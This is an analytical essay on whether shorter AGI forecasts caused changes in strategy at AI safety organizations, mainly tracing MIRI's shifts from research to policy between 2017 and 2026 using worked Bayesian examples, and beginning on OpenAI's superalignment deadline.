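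The simplest check is whether the forecast changed before the decision, because a forecast that changed in June can't have caused a decision made in March. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished several kinds of test by how much we learn when a claim passes or fails them. In a "hoop test", the researcher looks for evidence that should exist if the claim is true. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town on the day of the murder. Being abroad would clear him, but being in town doesn't show that he did it, since many other people were there too. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, such as a suspect standing over the body with a gun that has just been fired. Finding it is nearly conclusive, but its absence proves little because most murderers are never seen that way.

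The claim that short timelines caused a change of strategy must pass a hoop test, which is that the people who made the decision knew about the new forecast at the time. A smoking gun would be minutes showing that they rejected the new strategy at one meeting because they expected AGI in 20 years, then accepted it at a later meeting because they now expected AGI in 10.

An organization's own statement is usually much weaker evidence than this, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how weak. Suppose an organization would cite short timelines with probability 0.9 if they were a cause of its change, and with probability 0.6 if they were not. Before reading the announcement, an observer thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. If the announcement cites short timelines, the probability that they were a cause becomes:

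(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%

The statement raises the probability by only ten percentage points. Silence would have been more informative, because an organization moved by short timelines would rarely fail to mention them. If the announcement doesn't mention them, the probability falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%. Both results depend on how readily the organization would cite timelines that were not a cause:

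| Chance of citing timelines if they were not a cause | Probability that they were a cause, if cited | Probability that they were a cause, if not cited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% |

An organization that risks losing donors by talking about short timelines belongs near the bottom of the table, while one whose donors already expect AGI soon belongs near the top. The same statement can therefore be good evidence from one organization and almost worthless from another, or lose its value as evidence between 2017 and 2025.

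Repeating a stated reason adds little evidence that it is the real cause. An observer who counted a blog post, an interview and a fundraising letter as three independent pieces of evidence would reach 77%, but if the interview and the letter only repeat the blog post, the figure should stay at about 60%.

The observer might also look for a memo, written before the decision, in which the organization commits to changing course if its median forecast falls below ten years. Such a memo is unlikely to exist or become public whether or not timelines were a cause. This example assumes a 20% chance of finding one if they were and a 2% chance if they were not. If the memo and the statement are independent evidence, finding the memo raises the probability that timelines were a cause from 60% to 94%. Searching for one without success lowers it only from 60% to 55%.

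### Four tests

Outsiders seldom have minutes or memos, but they can usually find dated forecasts, announcements, some information about staff and budgets, and the behavior of similar organizations. With these, they can ask in each case whether the forecast changed before the strategy did, whether staff and money then moved to match the new strategy, whether the strategy responded when the forecast moved back, and whether other organizations with the same forecast acted alike.

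A new forecast can only have triggered a decision if it came first. The order is hard to establish because public dates often lag behind the events. MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and announced it in 2024, and people can discuss a forecast for months before they publish it. An organization can also write up a forecast to support a decision it is already close to making, so the forecast comes before the announcement but after the real choice. Even if the forecast did come first, a single event, such as the release of ChatGPT, may have changed both the forecast and the strategy.

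The test can also wrongly rule out a forecast that did matter, as it would for the organization in the worked example that turned to campaigning when its political chances improved. A failed test shows that a change in the forecast did not trigger the decision, but the forecast may still have been a condition for it.

An organization that believes its own argument should move staff, money or compute to the new work. If it doesn't, the announcement may have been mostly talk. But the transfer may take years, or it may fail because a funder withdraws or a new executive has other priorities, even if the forecast did persuade the people who made the plan. A growing organization can also change its priorities by putting all its new hires on the new work, without taking anyone off the old. When resources do follow, this confirms that the change was real but is weak evidence about its cause, because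 an organization that had wanted to do policy work all along would hire policy staff just as eagerly.

Checking whether the strategy changed when the forecast lengthened again comes closest to observing what the organization would have done without the short forecast. If a median forecast of 10 years caused the change and the median returns to 15, one would expect the organization to move at least some way back towards its old strategy, or to give a new argument for staying with the current one. If it does neither, it probably had other reasons for the change.

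An organization may keep its new strategy after its forecast lengthens, however, even if the forecast was a real cause of the original change. It may be unable to rehire the researchers it let go. The revision may also be too small to matter, since in the worked example the best plan changes only when the forecast crosses 12.5 years. Or other conditions may have changed. If the campaign's chance of success has risen from 20% to 30%, the threshold rises to about 21 years, and the organization should continue campaigning at a forecast of 15 years. Similarly, a return to the old strategy is not evidence that the forecast was a real cause if the organization went back because the new work had lost its funding.

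If several organizations expect AGI equally soon and only one changes course, the forecast was not enough by itself to produce the change, though it may still have been necessary. An organization that can talk to politicians will respond to a short timeline differently from one that can train models. Organizations may also deliberately divide the work, as Ord recommends, or share a median forecast but disagree about the chance of very early AGI.

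Similar changes across organizations are also unreliable evidence that a forecast caused them. AI risk organizations share funders, read the same essays and hire from each other, so several may change strategy together because one funder's priorities changed or because they are following one organization's example. Organizations that change strategy also tend to announce it, while those that considered the same forecast and didn't change usually publish nothing, so a comparison limited to announcements would leave out most of the organizations that count against the forecast as a cause.

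## MIRI's strategy documents, 2017 to 2020: shorter timelines and a new research program

MIRI's strategy update of April 2017 is the clearest case of an alignment organization writing that a new forecast had changed its plans. MIRI gave four pieces of evidence for the forecast and noted that there was more. AI research was becoming more exciting and better funded, which would draw in talented people. DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI lab had stated that AGI was their goal, and more researchers were willing to think about general intelligence. Research groups associated with AGI showed clearer signs of profitability. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had shown that AI could beat the best human players without any new conceptual breakthrough. MIRI's staff were struck by how few obstacles DeepMind met when it scaled up existing methods, and they lowered their estimate of how many breakthroughs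 AI still needed to rival humans in other domains.

MIRI's research staff on average gave a "moderately higher probability" to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. They disagreed about timelines, and collectively they still gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI not existing by 2035. MIRI published no percentages, but if the probability of AGI before 2035 rose from 25% to 35%, for example, the median wait would fall from about 43 years to 29 under the exponential forecasts used earlier. A change of that size would rarely reverse a choice between two plans unless the organization was already close to indifferent, though it could justify moving some effort from one to the other.

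As a result, MIRI decided to put more weight on its relationships with the leading AI groups, and planned to focus its outreach that year on exchanging views with OpenAI, DeepMind, other safety groups and funders. It also decided to shift its research somewhat towards work that would produce useful results sooner and suit an AGI resembling present-day machine learning.

### Directions MIRI was already taking

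MIRI said that it had already been moving in both directions and was now doing so "more quickly and confidently". Its earlier decisions support this. In 2016, researchers at Google and OpenAI published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of research problems. MIRI responded by doing less broad outreach to the AI community and working more with researchers it knew at the leading groups. That would have been sensible even if AGI were fifty years away, because people at those groups were now working on safety. The rise of such groups was also part of MIRI's evidence for shorter timelines, so the same events may have changed both its forecast and its strategy.

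MIRI had also begun to change its research. In August 2016, it announced that about half of its research would go to a new agenda called "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", which assumed that highly capable AI would resemble the machine learning systems of the time (MIRI, 2016). The rest would stay with "agent foundations", mathematical work on how an AI system should make decisions and reason about itself. One of several reasons for the new agenda was that it might encourage machine learning researchers to work on alignment. MIRI did not say in the announcement that timelines had become shorter. A forecast may still have influenced the decision, since the agenda's assumption is most plausible if AGI arrives early.

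The 2017 update is therefore best read as describing a forecast that sped up changes already under way. MIRI gave only one example of this, and it was small. Nate Soares, its executive director, had handed administrative and communications work to colleagues so that he could spend more time on research.

### Money and engineers

MIRI planned to spend $2.1–2.5 million in 2017, up from $1.75 million in 2016, but it had planned most of this increase before it announced its new forecast. According to MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018), the 2016 fundraising post had projected spending of $2–2.2 million for 2017. Actual spending was just under $2.1 million, within that range. It would have been higher if the researchers on the machine learning agenda had not left for other projects.

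MIRI grew much faster later, spending about $6 million in 2019, according to MIRI (2019), and slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. It could afford this because donations in 2017 had reached $5.85 million, more than two and a half times the 2016 total. About 42% of that money came in cryptocurrency, after prices rose sharply, and the foundation Open Philanthropy raised its contribution from $500,000 to $1.25 million. MIRI wrote that this unexpected success let it pursue its growth plans "with a lot more confidence".

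The plan to expand also predated the forecast. In its December 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) said it had discussed in 2015 running several research programs at once, when it could support a larger team. It said it was now going ahead because its view of the strategic situation had changed, and referred readers to the April update for details. It hoped to hire about ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers.

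The same proposal existed in 2015 with a different condition attached, as one would expect if the plan came before the reason given for it. By the end of 2017 MIRI had both the money and the shorter forecast, so the timing can't show which mattered more. MIRI did say that if it raised only $625,000 in the appeal, it could grow in 2018 but would probably have to halt or slow its growth in 2019. It said it would need $850,000 to pay for the whole two-year plan, and it raised over $2.5 million. The money was therefore necessary for growth on that scale, but MIRI never made a comparable statement about what it would have done with a longer timeline.

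Hiring went more slowly than fundraising. MIRI had already recruited its first two engineers, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton, when it published the appeal. A year later it had added two of the ten research staff it wanted. By May 2019 it had added three, and MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) put the most likely total for the end of 2019 at six to eight.

### What the new program was

MIRI did not describe the research until November 2018. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) gave its aim as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without constantly lapsing into nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student can now learn to reason about correctly. MIRI's staff would write software to test their intuitions about alignment and so become less confused about it.

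The most ambitious part of the program sought entirely new foundations for optimization that would be transparent and easier to align. These were meant as an alternative to gradient descent, which developers use to train neural networks through repeated small adjustments. Soares called the work "blue sky" research and wrote that MIRI was not particularly focused on deep neural networks.

This is hard to reconcile with the second consequence MIRI had drawn from its forecast. If AGI was now more likely to resemble present-day machine learning, the obvious response was to study present-day machine learning. MIRI instead cut back the agenda that did so, because it had found that work less tractable, and put its hopes in methods that AI developers were not using. Soares thought an AGI built on principles like those of current systems would be too opaque to align, even after major progress in making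 such systems robust. That would make an alternative worth seeking even if developers were unlikely to adopt it in time. But this argument is about the difficulty of alignment and would apply equally with a longer timeline.

Soares also expected deconfusion to have what Ord called serial depth, meaning that some confusions could be resolved only after others. A shorter timeline should therefore have counted against deconfusion.

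The program's origins also predate the forecast. MIRI researcher Benya Fallenstein began its predecessor about three years before the 2018 update, and at least one of the new directions drew heavily on approaches Soares was considering in 2015. At first nobody at MIRI knew whether Fallenstein's ideas would work. By 2018 the ideas had led to further lines of research that the staff found exciting, which was a good reason to expand the program regardless of when AGI would arrive.

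Soares gave three reasons for wanting to hire quickly. MIRI had more money, and it could now use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas its earlier research had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. He also wrote that "haste is essential", because nobody knew how much time was left and many of the staff were somewhat alarmed by the speed of progress in machine learning. The forecast contributed to the hurry, but it explains little about why MIRI chose this research over any other.

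### Why MIRI stopped publishing most of its research

In April 2017, MIRI said that it would keep its exploratory research private at least until late that year. It wanted to avoid giving other people ideas that might bring AGI closer, and to spare its researchers from having to consider whether each result was safe to publish. The first reason concerns the effect of MIRI's work on timelines, so an organization that expected AGI in 2070 could have had the same worry.

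By November 2018 the policy covered most of MIRI's research. One of Soares's reasons for it was speed. MIRI was in a hurry, and its researchers reported that they thought more freely in closed retreats, where they knew nobody would share their ideas. Short timelines make that gain in speed more valuable. But they weaken another of his reasons, the worry about helping AI developers, because if existing methods were already close to producing AGI, a new theory from MIRI would have little time to influence how developers built it.

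Soares accepted this, but replied that MIRI disagreed internally about timelines and that he did not want a policy that was safe only if they were short. The secrecy was therefore partly a precaution in case AGI was far away. He said MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because secrecy makes it harder to recruit, collaborate and raise money. MIRI could now accept these drawbacks because funding was less of a constraint and outreach seemed less like its strength.

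The policy also fitted poorly with MIRI's wish for closer relationships with the leading groups, which had been the first consequence of the 2017 forecast. MIRI now expected more trouble collaborating with outside researchers on its new work. Soares wrote that MIRI was no longer trying to influence the wider field, since many other people were already doing that. MIRI could still talk privately to OpenAI and DeepMind, but those relationships were much less prominent in the 2018 update than in the 2017 one.

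### Why the program ended

In December 2020, MIRI announced that it was scaling the program back. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the part he had been most excited about, the search for new foundations, had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too difficult, or the theory was flawed. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others began exploring new ideas. MIRI had no replacement plan and didn't turn to policy until 2023.

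In December 2019, MIRI reported "steady progress" but was already unhappy with how little the program had produced. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) gave slower progress than expected as the reason for scaling back and did not mention timelines.

The longer announcement did mention timelines. Soares wrote that part of the reason for losing hope was that the work was going too slowly, given how far off AGI might be and how hard alignment seemed. He described the field as working under a deadline, so a project that moves too slowly should be dropped in favor of one with a real chance. He did not say that the deadline had moved closer since 2018.

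A timeline forecast can affect a decision to drop a research program even if the forecast hasn't changed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a group will give up a program once its chance of succeeding before AGI falls below 25%. Bad results then raise the median time the research needs from 20 years to 60. In the simple model used earlier, if the median time to AGI is 15 years, the chance of finishing first falls from 43% to 20%, and the group gives up. If it is 30 years, the chance falls from 60% to 33%, and the group carries on. Similarly, in MIRI's explanation, the results triggered the decision, and the expected deadline determined how slow a program MIRI would tolerate.

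MIRI did not change strategy for lack of money. It had received more than $6 million that year and felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser. The pandemic may have affected the timing. Many researchers had moved into shared houses in rural areas, and MIRI reported that they got feedback faster and changed direction more often there. It described the move away from the 2017 program as the biggest of these changes in direction.

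### Changes before 2017

MIRI had changed course several times before it ever cited shorter timelines as a reason.

| Date | Change | Main reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 2003 | From accelerating smarter-than-human AI to alignment | Yudkowsky concluded that greater intelligence does not bring greater morality |
| About 2006 | Towards building communities | Probably a shortage of talented people |
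| 2013 | From outreach to mathematical research | Others were better placed to do outreach, and MIRI to do the mathematics |
| 2016 | Half of research to machine learning | A second approach to alignment, and one that might draw in machine learning researchers |

MIRI's later accounts give the reason for the 2003 change, but they make the change look more sudden than it was. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a secondary source, shows that the founders had made creating "Friendly" AI their official purpose in 2000 and published guidelines for it in 2001. In April 2003, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the organization needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he planned a book on rationality to attract talent. The community building that began around 2006 probably grew out of the same need for talent, since it included the websites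 where he wrote at length about rationality.

The 2013 change is much better documented. After months of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI decided to do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI (MIRI 2013). It doubted that more outreach would achieve much, and institutes at Oxford and Cambridge could do it with a prestige that MIRI lacked. It was also easier to interest academics in mathematical problems than in broad questions of strategy. MIRI named "AI timelines agnosticism" as one of the assumptions behind its strategic research that others might not share, so it was hardly arguing from a belief that AGI was close.

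This explanation was incomplete. MIRI's *2013 in Review* later reported that the cut in outreach mostly continued a provisional decision from mid-2012, which depended on Singularity University completing its proposed purchase of MIRI's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, one participant said that his reasons for moving to technical research differed somewhat from Yudkowsky's. He thought that nobody else would start the technical work, and that doing it would lead to insights about strategy that they could not get any other way. A year after the change, MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) kept to the same course for largely the same reasons.

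This history makes the 2017 statement somewhat better evidence than a similar statement from an organization that attributes every change of strategy to timelines. MIRI's record suggests that it did not readily cite timelines when they were not a cause. But four changes are a small sample, and short timelines had become a more respectable reason by 2017. MIRI also admitted that it was already moving in the same directions, which would be an odd thing to add to an invented reason.

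## MIRI's strategy documents, 2021 to 2026: from research to policy and public communication

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a plan to replace its failed research program. Its staff continued some older research on a small scale, debated with other alignment researchers, and wrote up their very bleak views of the situation. Late in 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that he considered "the present gameboard to look incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. On April Fools' Day 2022, he announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy, in which people would keep trying to improve humanity's chances without expecting to succeed. In June he published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect that AGI would kill everyone.

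MIRI later explained that its pessimism came partly from expecting AI to surpass humans soon, but mainly from how little anyone understood about aligning such AI. In its view, researchers had made little progress, and most of them either worked on side issues or assumed the hardest problems away. MIRI thought an international agreement to stop the development of AGI would be so hard to reach and enforce that a technical solution was still more likely to succeed.

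### The events of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2023, Yudkowsky explained his views on the podcast Bankless, and in March OpenAI released GPT-4. Two weeks later, TIME published an article in which he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, under an international agreement that governments would enforce. The article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week. According to Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, it prompted some concerned questions at a White House press briefing.

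Two better-known scientists, the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, soon made similar warnings respectable by speaking publicly about the danger. In May, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

In October, Malo Bourgon became MIRI's chief executive and Soares became its president. One reader commented on the announcement, "I'm excited to see MIRI focus more on public communications," and suggested that MIRI might need a policy division. The reader wrote that Congress would be unusually willing to learn about AI for the next few months, and that until recently almost nobody had been making MIRI's case there. In December, Bourgon was one of sixteen people at a Senate forum on AI risk. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking them how likely they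 thought a doomsday scenario was.

MIRI dates its change of strategy to 2023, without naming a month, and announced it in January 2024. One of its stated reasons was the friendly reception of Yudkowsky's interview and article, which served as a trial of public communication, intended or not. MIRI must therefore have made at least part of the decision after they appeared.

### The reasons MIRI gave

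Besides MIRI's loss of hope in a technical solution, Bourgon cited the moderate success of its public communication. He also listed three developments of 2023 that had pushed MIRI towards influencing policymakers. The public and policymakers had been more receptive to arguments about extinction than MIRI expected, and the Overton window had shifted, including among AI researchers. The third was that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and GPT-4 were more impressive than some staff had expected.

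Only the third development bears on the forecast. MIRI already had short timelines, and the new models made only "some of us" even more pessimistic. These people now found it more plausible that developers could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances. Needing fewer advances usually means an earlier date, but MIRI did not give one.

MIRI had drawn a similar conclusion in 2017, when AlphaGo led it to lower its estimate of how many breakthroughs AI still needed. It responded then by expanding its research and keeping most of the results private. In 2023 it made research a lower priority and made its case in newspapers. Something besides the news about AI must have led to such different decisions. Two obvious possibilities are that the 2017 program had failed and that politicians had started to listen.

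Bourgon wrote that the situation at the end of 2023 looked "a little less bleak" than it had a year earlier, and he attributed the new hope to the change in the public conversation. A shorter forecast can make a political campaign the best remaining option, but it should also have made MIRI more pessimistic. This suggests that the main news of 2023 for MIRI was not that AGI was closer.

MIRI still thought its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but chose them because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an essay by a sympathetic outsider, concedes that a campaign whose own leaders expect it to fail seems absurd on the surface. The essay explains it as the "least-doomed strategy" available to people who think disaster is about 99% likely.

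MIRI also had little reason to play down its forecast. Many readers of LessWrong, the online forum where it posted the update, already worried about early AGI and would have accepted "our timelines got shorter" as a reason without much argument. MIRI is more believable because it didn't use this easy explanation.

### What "in time" means

When MIRI wrote that nobody was likely to solve alignment in time, it was comparing the pace of research with a deadline, as Soares had done when he scaled back the 2017 program. MIRI's account of 2020 to 2023 is mostly about slow research, with little about the deadline moving closer.

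The effect of the deadline depends on how long the research would take. In the simple model used earlier, suppose that a political campaign has a 5% chance of success and the median wait for AGI is nine years, as in the 2023 forecasts of MIRI's researchers. The campaign is then the better plan only if research needs a median of more than 171 years. If research needs 500 years, the campaign is the better plan as long as the median wait for AGI is less than about 26 years.

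The 5% and the 500 years are invented, but they are close to what people at MIRI said. In the comments on the update, a member of MIRI's staff discussed how hard it would be to show policymakers that humanity is "very likely generations away from solving alignment". Someone who believes that would choose the same strategy with a forecast of 9 years or 20, but might choose a different one with a forecast of 50.

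Soares and Yudkowsky held a more extreme view than some of their colleagues. According to a footnote in the update, they believed that humans at their present level of cognitive ability should not attempt to align superintelligence. They thought people should first enhance human intelligence, for example by "uploading" (running a person's mind on a computer), and let the enhanced people work on alignment. Ten extra years of ordinary research would do little for this plan, so they wanted a halt long enough for a different and probably much slower project. Their support for policy therefore depended less on the exact date of AGI than it would have if they had thought alignment research was merely running late, as a colleague might.

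### The poll of MIRI's researchers

The only numbers MIRI published with its decision are from the fall 2023 poll, which had a median of 9 years, a mean of 14.6 and one answer of 52. The poll shows that most of the researchers had short timelines at that point, but not that their timelines had become shorter, because MIRI published no earlier poll that asked comparable people the same question. The poll came half a year after the TIME article, so it can't have prompted MIRI's first steps into public debate. MIRI gave no separate figures for the leaders who made the decision.

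In 2017, MIRI's research staff collectively gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI *not* existing by 2035. By the fall of 2023, a majority expected it within ten years (before the end of 2033), though the comparison is rough. MIRI also wrote that AGI "no longer seems likely" to be 30 or more years away.

MIRI's forecasts therefore probably got shorter between 2017 and 2023. But its staff had changed in those years, and the 2023 poll used a definition of AGI that MIRI had not used in 2017, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus. The comparison also doesn't show when the forecasts changed. If most of the change came before ChatGPT, as the phrase "already had short timelines" suggests, MIRI had short timelines for some time without turning to policy.

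### Disagreement inside and outside MIRI

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the new priorities, and MIRI included her objection in a footnote to the update. She accepted that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to hire more staff for empirical work. She also recommended technical research that could support regulation, such as work on safety standards, and technical arguments for government advisers and decision-makers at AI companies. She expected more from this than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

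Thiergart disagreed about what MIRI was good at and how quickly politics could produce results, but she did not dispute the forecast. Her advice depends on there being a medium term, so it would make little sense to someone who was sure AGI was two years away, but it is compatible with a median of nine years.

A commenter on LessWrong objected to MIRI's pessimism about research, arguing that people might solve alignment within ten years, "perhaps much sooner", because so few had really tried. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had developed original approaches, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. In the late nineteenth century, physicists spent decades searching for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, until Einstein dropped the assumption. Conceptual progress of this kind can look like nothing to outsiders until it is finished. The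 commenter wanted more people to develop their own approaches and worried about the growing push towards policy.

This objection is compatible with MIRI's timeline. If research needs a median of ten years and AGI is nine years away, research has a 47% chance of finishing first in the same simple model, and few political campaigns are likely to have better odds. Two people with identical forecasts can reach opposite strategies if one expects alignment to take a decade and the other expects it to take centuries. The commenter's historical examples are weak support for the ten-year estimate, since Einstein, Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, and problems that stayed unsolved for centuries don't come to mind as easily. But the examples do show that a lack of visible progress is poor evidence that a solution is far away.

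Wei Dai, who has argued with MIRI about its strategy since at least 2011, thought MIRI had once been overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly and was now probably overconfident that alignment was out of reach. He worried that if alignment research appeared to make progress in the next few years, MIRI could lose the credibility it would need to make any other argument about AI risk.

The same MIRI staff member replied that MIRI did not rely on this premise alone, but wanted to keep it because it was true and mattered to the argument. The staff member was not nervous about assuming that "we won't crack open alignment in time", and would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without that assumption.

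This reply is the closest MIRI's staff came in writing to stating what would have changed the decision. It is one person's opinion, but it is consistent with the update. This person would have seen a weaker case for government intervention if the timeline had been long enough or the problem easier. The strategy depended on the forecast, even though nobody had to revise the forecast in 2023.

Some people who want to slow AI development don't rely on the premise. Wei Dai estimated about a 50% chance of losing most of the future's value because alignment fails, and about a 50% chance of losing it some other way even if alignment succeeds. He considered the combined probability of about 75% more than enough to justify a pause.

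### What MIRI did afterwards

Following its announcement, MIRI started a technical governance team in the spring of 2024. The team at first consisted of Thiergart and the researcher Peter Barnett, and MIRI planned to expand it to five to eight people by the end of the year. It worked on the technical side of regulation, which was part of what Thiergart had recommended in her dissent. In May, MIRI published a communications strategy whose objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

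The cuts to research went further than MIRI had announced. In January 2024, MIRI wrote that it would continue its alignment research and expand the research team, but by June the agent foundations team was leaving. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* reported that Soares and Yudkowsky had become more pessimistic about such work as AI capabilities advanced rapidly. MIRI therefore connected a research decision to the speed of AI progress, but that decision concerned one team and came the year after MIRI had turned to policy.

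MIRI's total spending changed much less than its work did.

| Year | MIRI's spending |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | $7.7 million, the highest of 2019–2024 |
| 2022 | $5.4 million, the lowest of 2019–2024 |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected late in the year) |
| 2025 | $7.1 million (projected in December) |
| 2026 | $8 million (median projection) |

For 2026, MIRI expected to spend $3.2 million on outreach, $2.6 million on operations and $2.3 million (28%) on research. "Research" includes most of its governance work, so alignment research can account for only part of that 28%. Its communications team had about seven full-time members at the end of 2025, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and it planned to hire more. In 2020, when MIRI's staff was at its largest, it spent nearly as much in total, but its main work was alignment research.

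The largest product of the new strategy was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September 2025 and reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. Its central claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. This claim does not depend on when superintelligence is built, although readers might feel less need to act on it if superintelligence were fifty years away. MIRI reported that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned, and that members of Congress had said it influenced their thinking.

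The governance team worked out what a halt would involve. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), compares four scenarios for how governments might handle AI, including light regulation similar to today's and a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's projects. It concludes that every scenario carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe except one, in which countries build an "off switch" for AI development and then halt it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues then proposed terms for such a halt, under which people could keep using existing AI applications that are safe. MIRI's staff also helped draft the European Union's code of practice for AI and testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons.

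MIRI kept to this course in 2026. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily news service that also covers jobs, robots and privacy, in the hope that readers who come for those subjects will stay for the long-term risks. In the same quarter, MIRI argued in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, that the American government should lead in coordinating a global halt, and its governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a machine learning conference. In the fall, MIRI wrote that "the global conversation on AI has begun". As in 2023, it pointed to events that had changed what people were willing to discuss: the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, calls by the heads of AI companies for a possible slowdown, and a series of incidents with rogue AI systems.

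### How MIRI has described its timelines since

MIRI's public forecasts became slightly shorter at the upper end after it changed strategy. In its *Briefing on Extinction Risk from AI*, from September 2024, MIRI wrote that it would be "uncomfortable ruling out" superintelligence within a year or two and would be surprised if it were still several decades away. In a later version, the *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, MIRI wrote that it would not be surprised by superintelligence in two or five years, but would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. MIRI's strategy stayed the same, as one would expect if its forecast was already far too short for research to be the better plan.

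MIRI also emphasizes timelines more in its appeals to the public than in its explanation of the decision. On its website, MIRI writes that recent advances have "dramatically shortened estimates of when superintelligence will arrive", that safety work has not kept up, and that the world therefore needs a moratorium. It does not say whose estimates. Someone who read only this page could easily conclude that MIRI turned to policy because its own timelines had just shortened, but that is not the reason MIRI gave in January 2024.

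There is an innocent explanation, since the website argues for what governments should do, and many people outside the field did shorten their estimates after ChatGPT. But this also makes the website poor evidence of why MIRI changed its strategy. The date of the change has also become unclear, since MIRI wrote in June 2026 of its "strategy pivot in 2024", the year it announced the change.

### Other explanations for the change

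The first alternative explanation is that MIRI's research program failed. This explains why MIRI was free to do something new and why its leaders had so little hope in research, but not why they chose policy or why they did so in 2023. MIRI gave up on the program's main line of work in 2020, then went two years without adopting a policy strategy, although it had lost much of its hope in research and believed that AI might surpass humans soon.

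Public attention to AI is the main event in the 2023 entry of MIRI's own brief history. MIRI writes there that ChatGPT started a much wider discussion of extinction risk, and that it then shifted much of its focus to communication. The entry doesn't mention timelines, though the one for 2017 does. The new attention probably set off the change, but it would not have been enough without MIRI's earlier pessimism, because an organization that expected its research to succeed could have used the attention to recruit researchers.

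ChatGPT and GPT-4 affected MIRI's strategy and also some staff members' forecasts, so it is hard to rule out that the forecasts contributed to the change in strategy. A staff member who became more alarmed in March 2023 may have supported the new strategy for that reason, which is consistent with MIRI's account. But the political effect of the releases would have given MIRI a reason to change even if nobody's forecast had moved. Without that effect, MIRI would still have considered a campaign nearly hopeless, even if forecasts had changed.

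MIRI's earlier documents contain no sign that its leaders had long wanted to do policy work, though they may have wanted to and used the events of 2023 as an opportunity to start. MIRI cut back its public outreach in 2013 and wrote in 2018 that it was no longer trying to influence the wider field. It already had a plan to expand research in 2015, before it linked that plan to its new forecast, but there is no comparable earlier plan for a campaign to halt AI.

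Fundraising is a weak explanation for the decision. MIRI received large donations in 2020 and 2021 and spent less while it searched for a plan, so it was under no pressure to find new donors in 2023. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) reported that it had $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, and had called off a fundraiser planned for that year. It did not know how many of the people who had paid for alignment research would pay for a political campaign. Its new message was simpler and might attract more support, but if it could not raise the money, it would have to change its plans drastically.

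When MIRI finally held a fundraiser in December 2025, it had trouble persuading some donors to support its new strategy. When people in an online discussion asked for its track record, MIRI replied that it planned to try things unlike anything it had done before, so its past results were of limited help in judging them. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a total of $3.4 million, 57% of the target, including $1.6 million in matching funds. About 350 people gave, 195 of them for the first time. These new donors provided only 38% of the money from individuals, so MIRI still depended mostly on previous supporters.

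The large donations came about three years after MIRI began its campaign, so they can't have caused it. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Because the money makes it easier for MIRI to continue the campaign, it is now harder to know whether MIRI would continue without it.

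## OpenAI's four-year superalignment goal: interviews, compute and insiders' accounts

In the year that MIRI gave up hope of finishing alignment research in time, OpenAI set itself a deadline for finishing it. When OpenAI announced its superalignment team in July 2023, it wrote that superintelligence "seems far off now" but that "we believe it could arrive this decade". It gave no probability, and "could" is even weaker than the "plausible" that 80,000 Hours used. OpenAI also didn't claim that its forecast had become shorter, whereas MIRI had said in 2017 that its forecast had. The remaining question is why OpenAI chose its deadline and budget, and whether a short forecast accounts for either.

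OpenAI explained in a footnote why it was preparing for superintelligence and not just for AGI. It had "a lot of uncertainty" about how fast the technology would develop over the next few years, so it chose the more difficult target. A team that was confident of a long gap between the two could have aligned AGI and left superintelligence for later.

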